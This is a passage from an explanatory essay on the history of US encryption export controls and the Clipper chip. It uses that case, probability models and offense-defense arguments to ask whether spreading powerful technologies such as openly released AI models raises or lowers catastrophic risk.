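# Did Spreading Powerful Technology Raise or Lower Catastrophic Risk? Encryption, Other Past Cases and AI

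## Encryption and the controls that were lifted

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right secret, called a key, can read it. Soldiers and diplomats have used it for centuries. In the early 1990s the United States still classed encryption products as munitions, and a company generally needed a State Department license to sell a strong one abroad. Officials warned that if strong encryption spread freely, criminals and hostile governments would use it to hide from the police and intelligence agencies. It spread anyway, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Comparing those warnings with what followed can help show whether letting a powerful technology spread makes catastrophe more or less likely.

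### Keys and key length

An encryption program uses a key, which is a long number, to turn a readable message into what looks like noise. The method can be public. In a well-designed system, all the security depends on keeping the key secret, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report ordered by Congress. If the method has no flaw, even an attacker who knows the whole design must try one key after another, which cryptographers call a brute-force search.

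The length of a key, measured in binary digits, or bits, determines how long it takes to try every possible key, and each added bit doubles that time. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, testing about 830,000 keys a second. The same machine would have needed roughly 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, because there are 65,536 times as many. The National Research Council estimated that the computing power available at a given price doubled every year and a half. At that rate, a search becomes about a thousand times easier every fifteen years, which has the same effect as shortening the key by about ten bits.

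Until the 1970s, two people exchanging encrypted messages needed the same key, and someone had to deliver it safely beforehand, by courier or registered mail. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) treats this publication as the start of the dispute over encryption. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, a working system based on the idea.

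Two parties who had never met could now communicate in secret. They could also sign documents electronically, which a shop and a customer on opposite sides of the world would both need. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones, because their mathematical structure gives an attacker something better than guessing to work with. The Council's committee thought about 1,024 bits appropriate to protect a 56-bit key.)

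### The 40-bit limit

The National Research Council understood from senior officials that the export controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because the intelligence agencies expected to lose some of their ability to intercept communications eventually and wanted to slow that loss. The other was to keep the government informed about what firms were making, since they had to disclose this when applying for a license.

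Two lists governed encryption exports. The State Department ran the Munitions List. It could take as long as it liked over an application and refuse it on broad grounds of national interest, and courts could not review its decisions. The Commerce Department ran a list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its officials had 120 days to decide and needed specific grounds for a refusal, and courts could review their decisions. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used either of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys, and 40 bits became the practical limit for ordinary software. The committee looked for an analysis behind the figure, found none and attributed it to political compromise.

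The limit on key strength had gaps, some of them deliberate. Products built only for banking could use keys of any strength, because the security authorities accepted that the world's financial system deserved good protection. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering were also exempt. American companies could usually get licenses for strong encryption in their own foreign offices.

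No law limited the encryption Americans could buy or use at home, but the export rule still shaped the domestic market because American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a longer key cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more, so many firms sold the weaker export-grade version everywhere. Netscape, which made a leading web browser, sold a strong boxed version in American shops, but the version people could download had to meet the export limit. Downloading was so much easier that most American users had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not bother.

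### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give the public strong encryption and let the police in as well. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, had developed a microchip called Clipper for use in telephones. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds copies of the keys and releases them to the authorities under a court order. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described the workings in 1994. Dorothy Denning had reviewed the system as an outside expert and Miles Smid managed the program, so theirs is a friendly account, but it is a precise one:

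1. At the factory, technicians loaded each chip with an identity number, an 80-bit key of its own and a "family" key common to all the chips. They split the chip's own key into two numbers, neither of any use alone. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury.
2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a fresh session key, which scrambled that conversation only.
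3. Each phone also sent an access field. This held the session key, locked with the chip's own key, plus the chip's identity number and a short checksum to expose tampering. The family key locked the whole bundle a second time. The receiving chip tested the field and would not accept a faulty one.
4. Police with a wiretap order fed the intercepted call into a special machine, which opened the outer layer and read the identity number. They took that number, with proof of their authority, to both agencies. Officers from each brought their half of the chip's key, the machine joined the halves, and the joined key unlocked the session key and then the call. When the order ran out, the police had to erase the chip's key.

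The NSA kept the cipher secret so that nobody could build a version without the access field. Using Clipper was "totally voluntary," according to the government's notice in the Federal Register (1994), but the administration hoped to make it the standard by buying in bulk. The Justice Department alone bought nine thousand Clipper phones at about $1,000 each, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026).

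Few others wanted them. The government asked for comments and received 320, of which two were favorable, and a poll in March 1994 found 80 percent of Americans opposed. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would ever choose the one code the government could unlock, and Denning and Smid conceded that anyone set on avoiding access could use another form of encryption. A voluntary scheme could catch only people who used whatever encryption came with the phone, so it would work only if it became the default.

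In mid-1994, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how users could defeat the police's access. The checksum in the access field was only 16 bits long, so in about 42 minutes a user could find a fake field that passed by trying many against a prototype card. The receiving chip would then accept the user's messages, but the police could not open them. The attack was too slow for live telephone calls, though it would have worked for email. It did not expose anyone's conversations.

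Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that it mattered so much to the wider policy, which outlived the chip by about three years. From 1994 the administration offered software versions in which private firms would hold the keys, and it was still promoting them in 1997. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in the dispute, and none called the flaw decisive. Most pointed to industry's argument that foreign customers would never buy a product to which the US government held the key. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which removed any hope of a common international system.

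Eleven people's memories of events 25 years earlier are weak evidence, and some of the eleven had lobbied for industry. One former NSA official instead credited the courts and the public outcry over privacy. But two people with no obvious reason to flatter the software companies also gave the commercial explanation: Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, and Denning, who had defended Clipper in public.

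### How the controls came off

The first open breach of the export controls began with an individual programmer, Philip Zimmermann, who in 1991 released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files with public-key methods. Sharing it inside the United States was legal, but copies soon turned up abroad, and the government treated posting software on the internet as a form of export. The Customs Service opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. PGP was hard to use and had few users. According to McConnell, policymakers considered it a minor concern and worried far more about what Microsoft might build into products that everybody already had.

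The National Research Council's report appeared the same year. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members held security clearances, and critics of Clipper had expected a panel with so many ties to the intelligence agencies and the police to side with the government. The report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that wide use was inevitable in the long run because export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. It advised that no law should bar any form of encryption within the country. It was more cautious about exports, recommending that the controls be relaxed "but not eliminated." 56-bit products would become easy to export at once, provided that their makers gave the government full technical details in confidence. Keeping some controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adjust.

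The administration made a partial concession in October 1996. Vice President Al Gore offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery, the new name for escrow. Licenses had to be renewed every six months, and a firm that made no progress could lose its license. On November 15 the president ordered that control over commercial encryption exports be transferred from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In a memorandum that day, Clinton (1996) cited the growing legitimate use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy.

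The transfer loosened controls less than it appeared to. The order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), gave the Justice Department a vote on the boards that reviewed exports. It also suspended, for encryption, the usual rule that Commerce must consider whether foreigners can already buy the same product elsewhere.

Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the State Department in 1995 for the right to publish a short encryption program he had written without getting a license. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. After the transfer to Commerce, she struck down the new rules too, calling them "even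 less friendly to speech," but the government won a stay of her order while it appealed.

A judge in Washington had ruled the other way, dismissing a complaint by the engineer Phil Karn as a political question. Karn could freely export a printed book containing encryption code but needed a license to export a disk with the same code on it. It is doubtful that the court cases influenced the administration. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that the cases never came up in the policy papers sent to senior officials.

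The government quickly lifted the remaining limits. In 1998 the administration freed most 56-bit exports and retreated from key recovery, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts. In September 1999 it announced that key length would no longer matter for most buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued on January 14, put this into effect. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to private buyers without a license, and could sell retail products even to foreign governments. In October a rule in the Federal Register (2000) removed the distinction between public and private buyers, and a 30-day wait, for the European Union and eight other countries.

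Some controls remained. Most products still had to pass a one-time government review before their first export. Exporters still needed a license to sell anything beyond retail products to foreign governments outside the favored group. The embargo on seven states that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) stayed in place, and the State Department kept control of military encryption. The government eased the rules again in 2002, giving mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits simpler treatment after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002).

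### What one case can settle

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from a few holders to many, whether by sale, publication, leak or independent invention. Encryption spread in all of these ways, except perhaps by a significant leak. Its history can help answer whether that diffusion raised or lowered catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or of the lasting failure of systems a society depends on. The case for distributing other powerful technologies widely, including AI, often depends on the spread of encryption having lowered that risk, or at least not raised it.

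The effect of lifting the controls cannot be proved, because there is no comparison case in which the United States kept them. Even while the controls were in force, their effect was hard to isolate. In 1996 few people anywhere used encryption, which supporters of the controls took as a sign of success. The National Research Council pointed out that Americans, who faced no restriction, hardly used it either, and concluded that indifference and the export rules probably both played a part.

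Catastrophes are also rare, so their absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a technology carried a one percent chance of catastrophe every year, the odds of getting through 25 years unharmed would still be better than three in four. Encryption may also be unusual in protecting far more than it threatens. If so, its history would be a poor guide to technologies with a different balance of protection and threat. To test this, we need to work out how diffusion changes risk and then look at technologies for which that balance was different.

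## How spreading a capability can raise or lower catastrophic risk

When a capability spreads, some people will use it to attack and others to protect themselves. Whether catastrophe becomes more likely depends on which group gains more and how much harm one successful attack can do. Advocates of wide distribution make five main arguments, all of which appear clearly in the dispute over publishing AI systems.

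### Five arguments for wide distribution

The simplest argument that spreading a capability lowers risk is that defenders outnumber attackers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote of "empowering society to defend itself." He favored open-source development, which would give everyone the most powerful AI models and let society identify and counter the harms together. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains how having more defenders helps in computer security. When one defender discovers a new method of attack, software can automatically send a description of it to all the others. Attackers who trade tools on public forums inform any defenders who read them. Nearly everyone needs protection, so there is also a large market for better defenses. But this is only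 one of nine arguments Lohn collected for the defense, alongside nine for the offense, such as that an attacker needs to succeed only once. He doubts that the field has a single answer.

Others argue that attackers will get the capability anyway. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible English, but held back its larger versions, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed Gokaslan and others in the dispute for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and found that the interviewees had taken much of their reasoning from computer security.

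The argument that open scrutiny removes flaws also comes from computer security. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and learning of them prompts programmers to fix them. He saw exceptions, however. For example, an army gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders can teach it little about them.

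A fourth argument is that restricting a capability can be dangerous because of the people who keep it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks come from whoever controls a technology. In "My techno-optimism", Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin similarly objected to plans to save the world by giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" (quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained). His alternative, "d/acc", would speed up defensive technologies in particular and keep control of them decentralized, rather than spread every technology.

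Finally, some say that forecasts of harm are usually exaggerated. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticized OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model later that year, he conceded that there were dangers but called them a reason for more openness, since researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

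Some of these arguments are hard to reconcile. Anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to a few companies cannot easily dismiss warnings about it as exaggerated. The two views are compatible if the danger comes from one group having a capability that others lack, but this assumes that many groups with the capability would restrain one another, which has to be argued separately.

### The case for holding some capabilities back

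The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

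- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No world body can reliably solve problems that need cooperation between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

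Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No single person could devastate civilization, because bombing hundreds of cities would still be very hard. But among billions of people, hundreds would probably be willing to destroy one city each, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. In the real world, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom calls that luck, because physicists did not know when they began their research that a bomb would be so difficult to build.

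Keeping the number of holders small would not remove every danger he describes. Mutual fear could start a war between just two nuclear powers if each knew that whoever struck first would survive. His remedy for widely held weapons is the kind of surveillance that critics of concentrated power fear. He imagines everyone wearing a collar of cameras and microphones, monitored by software and officials, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than one percent of world output. He sets aside the objections to such surveillance as familiar and does not claim to have answered them.

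*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a narrower case for nonproliferation. It proposes spreading a technology with both civilian and military uses if it favors defense, and restricting it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. It argues for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, but against one country holding a monopoly.

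They think that AI often favors the attacker, for example in biology, where a new germ can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. They also stress that publication is irreversible. Once a developer releases an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. They present nonproliferation as a way to gain time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure.

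Many advocates of open release could accept the rule Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because they believe AI favors defense. The two sides disagree mostly about the facts of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in each field and how bad the worst attack could be.

### Counting the holders

Elementary probability shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose that *n* people or groups hold a capability, and that each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that a particular holder does not is 1 − *p*. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

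P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here is how that works out with invented numbers:

| Holders | Yearly chance for each holder | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 9.5% |
| 1,000,000, with defenses that stop 99% of attempts | 1 in 1 billion | about 0.1% |

Each of the million holders is a thousand times less dangerous than each of the ten, but there are 100,000 times as many of them, so the total risk rises almost a hundredfold. To return it to its original level, defenses must stop about 99 percent of attempts. Lohn makes the same point about cyberattacks: if the number of attempts rises, defenders must cut the success rate of each one to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. He adds that frequent attackers are more likely to give themselves away, which makes them easier to trace and shut down.

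The arguments for distribution can all be put in these terms. If attackers would get the capability anyway, a release hardly changes *n*. If defenders outnumber attackers, or if scrutiny removes flaws, fewer attempts succeed. Critics of concentrated power think *p* is much higher for the ten holders than the table assumes, perhaps because power attracts people who would abuse it. If ten governments or companies each had a one percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the total annual risk would be about 9.6 percent, slightly higher than for the million holders. If the forecasts are exaggerated, *p* is lower for everyone than people fear. None of these claims is absurd, but each needs numbers, because only a large effect could offset a hundredfold difference.

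The formula works only if the holders act independently, and often they do not. Bostrom expects copycats, because one attack would give other people the idea. Copying does not change the chance of a first catastrophe, but it makes a second and third more likely. Shared defenses can also fail for everyone at once. If a million people have access to a system with one filter, and somebody publishes a way around it, the filter may go from stopping 99 percent of attempts to stopping almost none. Holders can also deter one another, as nuclear states do by threatening to retaliate, though such threats do not deter someone willing to die.

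Holders' risks are also not independent when they depend on the same unknown fact about the technology. Suppose nobody knows whether amateurs could make a certain weapon work. There is a 1 in 100 chance that they could, and if so, each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 in 10 million. But because the weapon works for everybody or for nobody, the chance of at least one catastrophe among a million holders in the first year is about 1 percent, rather than the 9.5 percent it would be if their risks were independent. If the weapon does work, we should expect about ten catastrophes in that year.

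In that bad case, halving the number of people who would use the weapon would still leave a catastrophe almost certain. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from an easily used black ball by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, and in many of the possible cases half as many attackers would still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

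### Who gains from a disclosure

Swire's minefield example shows that disclosure does not always favor the defender. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine who benefits when someone publishes a piece of research, a program or a trained model. They consider only deliberate misuse, not accidents, arms races or the general benefits of science, so their framework alone cannot settle whether to publish.

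**Counterfactual possession** is whether people would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. Defenders might also have it already, and a warning is of little use to a company whose own researchers know about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against considering only the most capable attackers. A state's intelligence service might be able to rebuild a model from scratch, but many other attackers could not.

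This is the basis of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Suppose 900,000 of the million holders in the table would have had the capability anyway. The yearly risk without the release would be about 8.6 percent, so the release adds only 0.9 percentage points of the 9.5 percent total, and it would be wrong to blame the publisher for the rest.

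But if ten publishers each add 100,000 holders, each raises the risk by only about one percentage point, while together they raise it from almost nothing to 9.5 percent. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sound advice for a profession that can agree on rules, but it is less convincing for a lone researcher whose competitors will publish anyway, because withholding her work may only delay the spread.

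Delaying the spread of a capability can still be valuable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how AI capabilities spread even if nobody releases a model, because better chips and methods make training cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders also benefit from these improvements, so they usually reach each new capability first. That gives them and their governments some time to prepare defenses before others catch up, unless a developer ends the delay by publishing its model's weights.

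**The capacity to absorb and apply knowledge** determines who can use a publication. Attackers have to notice it, understand it and have the other resources an attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where people are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, finished code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. When researchers used a detector to filter articles written by Grover, a fake news generator, the articles that got through were harder to detect than unfiltered ones.

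**The availability of solutions** matters because a warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks. But scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so publishing how to make a comparable virus would help attackers far more than doctors. Publishing a centrifuge design would be even worse, since it helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter. The number of people who will work on a solution also matters, and a public warning can increase it.

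**The difficulty of spreading a solution** is a separate obstacle, as the locksmiths' dispute of 2003 shows. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip nine years earlier, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one door. The remedy was to give up master keys, but that meant changing locks by hand all over the world and losing a convenience that building managers valued. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for publishing the method. He came from computer security, where a company can often fix millions of machines by sending out an update.

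Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research favors attackers more often than publishing software flaws does, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone and steal money. People are used to recognizing each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. The conclusion may not apply to every use of AI, because the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*.

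### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense in a single field can change as a capability spreads. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, in many conflicts the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

Their model of software flaws shows why. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, neither knowing what the other has found. The defender repairs everything she finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that she missed. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number of usable flaws is:

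S = A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a program that has ten, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5 such flaws. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. A better tool for finding flaws, given equally to both sides, could therefore make software less secure for years before making it much more secure.

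Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a particular point can hold it.
- With enough effort, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of effort, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires one at every incoming missile. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one will get through on average, and if the attacker fires a hundred, ten will. If both sides spend more, more missiles will get through, unless the defender can fire many interceptors at each missile, and those would probably get in each other's way.

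The software model assumes that no new flaws appear, although in practice programmers create them all the time. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems may go years without repairs, because operators cannot shut them down or because the company that wrote the software has closed. However, the defender does better than the model predicts if both sides use similar tools and so find the same flaws.

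Encryption is unusual because using a longer key takes little extra computation for the defender but multiplies the attacker's work. Where defenders gain the advantage only later, society first has to get through a period when attackers are ahead.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

A capability can make most years safer while making the worst possible year much worse. Suppose a medical technology, once it spreads, saves 1,000 lives a year but also creates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that someone will use it to kill 50 million people, a disaster that was impossible before. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so the technology saves a net 500 lives a year on average. In almost every year, only the benefit would appear in the statistics. Whether to accept the added risk depends partly on how much weight we give to the worst case, which we can't work out from an average.

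Conflicts can also become more frequent but smaller, or rarer but larger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states deciding how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, when attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. A moderate advantage is worse for both states, because they must spend heavily on arms to deter each other and the wars that occur are large.

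Bostrom thinks the risk depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb with a year's work. Some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The two weapons are equally hard to make, so counting the groups able to make them would not show the difference in harm.

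### What a record without catastrophe can show

A clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but it does count against higher levels of risk. If a technology carried a yearly risk of 9.5 percent, as for the million holders in the table, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of going 25 years without a catastrophe. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 97.5 percent. Such a record is therefore about twelve times as likely under the lower risk, which makes it strong evidence against the higher one.

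Twenty-five years without a catastrophe are much less help in distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, because such a record is likely under both. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up only about 56 percent confident in the lower figure. Yet at the higher figure, catastrophes would happen ten times as often, on average once in a hundred years rather than once in a thousand.

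This also assumes that the risk stayed the same. If the number of holders grew or the technology became easier to misuse, we can learn little about the later years from the early ones. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but only nine states have them, so we cannot infer from their record what would happen if thousands of private groups also had them.

Attempts, near misses and failed defenses happen more often than catastrophes, so we can learn more from them. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom notes that before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had also relied on calculation to rule out that the explosion would ignite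 the atmosphere. That calculation was correct, but the 1954 mistake is a reason to trust such calculations less than we would if we knew only that the world had survived.

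## Why encryption favors the defender, and what that depends on

The table shows how quickly an attacker's work grows as keys get longer. It gives the time needed to try every key, first with one machine that tests a billion keys a second and then with a billion such machines. On average, the attacker would find the right key about halfway through.

| Key length | One machine | A billion machines |
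|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (the old export limit) | 18 minutes | about a millionth of a second |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits (the Clipper chip) | 38 million years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | about 10^22 years | about 10 trillion years |

Users barely notice when an encryption key gets longer. In 2002 the US government replaced its old 56-bit standard cipher with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses keys of at least 128 bits. AES scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40 percent more computing but squares the number of possible keys.

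Faster computers help the attacker. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. But a 128-bit key is 72 bits longer, and even if computing power keeps doubling every year and a half, it will take 108 years to make up the difference. A millionfold increase in the number of attackers offsets only about 20 bits of key length, so the number of attackers, which matters a great deal with many technologies, makes almost no difference here.

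The "defender" in this comparison is anyone with a secret to keep. A smuggler who encrypts his messages has the same advantage over the police as a bank has over thieves.

### Ways around the key

These figures apply only to an attacker who has to guess the key, and attackers often have easier ways to read a message. The recipient needs it in readable form, so anyone who controls her phone can read it too, however long the key is.

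Many programs calculate the key from a password. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, and the machine in the table's first column would try them all in three and a half minutes. Designers can slow down each guess, which helps, but people often use names and dates, and attackers try those first.

Faulty code can do similar damage. A program has to choose its keys at random, and if a mistake leaves it choosing from only four billion possibilities, the same machine needs about four seconds to try them all. The encrypted messages would look normal, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

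Encryption also leaves most metadata exposed. A network can't deliver a message without its destination, so the company carrying it can usually record who wrote to whom, when and how much.

An attacker who can't break the encryption can still use these methods, but he often has to repeat the work for each target. So even if reading one person's messages is easy, reading everybody's would still take a great deal of effort.

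### Problems that nobody has proved hard

Public-key methods have a deeper weakness. Because the two keys are linked, anyone who has the public one could in principle calculate the private one. The system is secure only if that calculation takes too long to be practical.

In RSA, the owner of a key chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than starting from 3,233 and finding the two primes, and the difference in difficulty grows rapidly with the size of the numbers. When each prime has more than 400 digits, no published method could find them from their product on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

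Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency, relies on a different problem. A rule for "adding" points on a certain kind of curve produces other points on the curve. The user adds an agreed point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point, which she can compute quickly by repeated doubling. The best published general method for recovering the secret number takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. For a curve with about 2^256 points, that is about 2^128 steps, similar to guessing a 128-bit key.

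The size of that second figure depends on what mathematicians have discovered so far. There are 2^128 keys of 128 bits, but nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve calculation can't be reversed much faster than it can be today. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. How hard that problem is remains an open question. Ordinary ciphers such as AES have no proof of security either, but they don't need a public key that is mathematically linked to the secret one.

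A known method would solve both the RSA and elliptic-curve problems quickly, but it needs a much larger quantum computer than anyone has built. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist such machines. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on the difficulty of solving a large set of equations after someone has added a small random error to each answer. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to solve them. Mathematicians treat the problem with errors as one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

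The spread of encryption has left billions of devices dependent on a handful of such problems. If someone finds a fast way to solve one of them, every system that relies on it becomes weaker at once.

### Does open scrutiny make encryption stronger?

Without a proof, the best evidence that a method is secure is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. NIST held a public competition to choose AES. Cryptographers from several countries submitted fifteen designs and attacked one another's. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher.

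NIST selected its post-quantum methods in the same way, and the attacks removed weak candidates. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one called SIKE before NIST had made it a standard. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had been public for over a decade by then, so even years of failed attacks are limited evidence that a method is safe.

Only a few invited outsiders had reviewed the Clipper chip when Matt Blaze found a flaw in its access field. The flaw let users evade police surveillance but did not expose their conversations, so Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, is only partly right to treat it as a demonstration that the government's safeguards could themselves create security weaknesses. The case is better evidence that a small group of chosen reviewers can miss what an independent researcher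 finds.

Dual EC DRBG supports the case for open scrutiny less well. It generated the random numbers that programs use to make keys, and NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number and a small sample of the output could predict everything the generator produced next.

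Outside researchers found the problem within about a year, but their warning could protect users only if somebody acted on it, and the method remained a standard for years. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing a NIST standard, and NIST then withdrew the method, as Castro recounts. Nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number, so the back door is still only suspected, though with good reason.

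### What AI found in 2026

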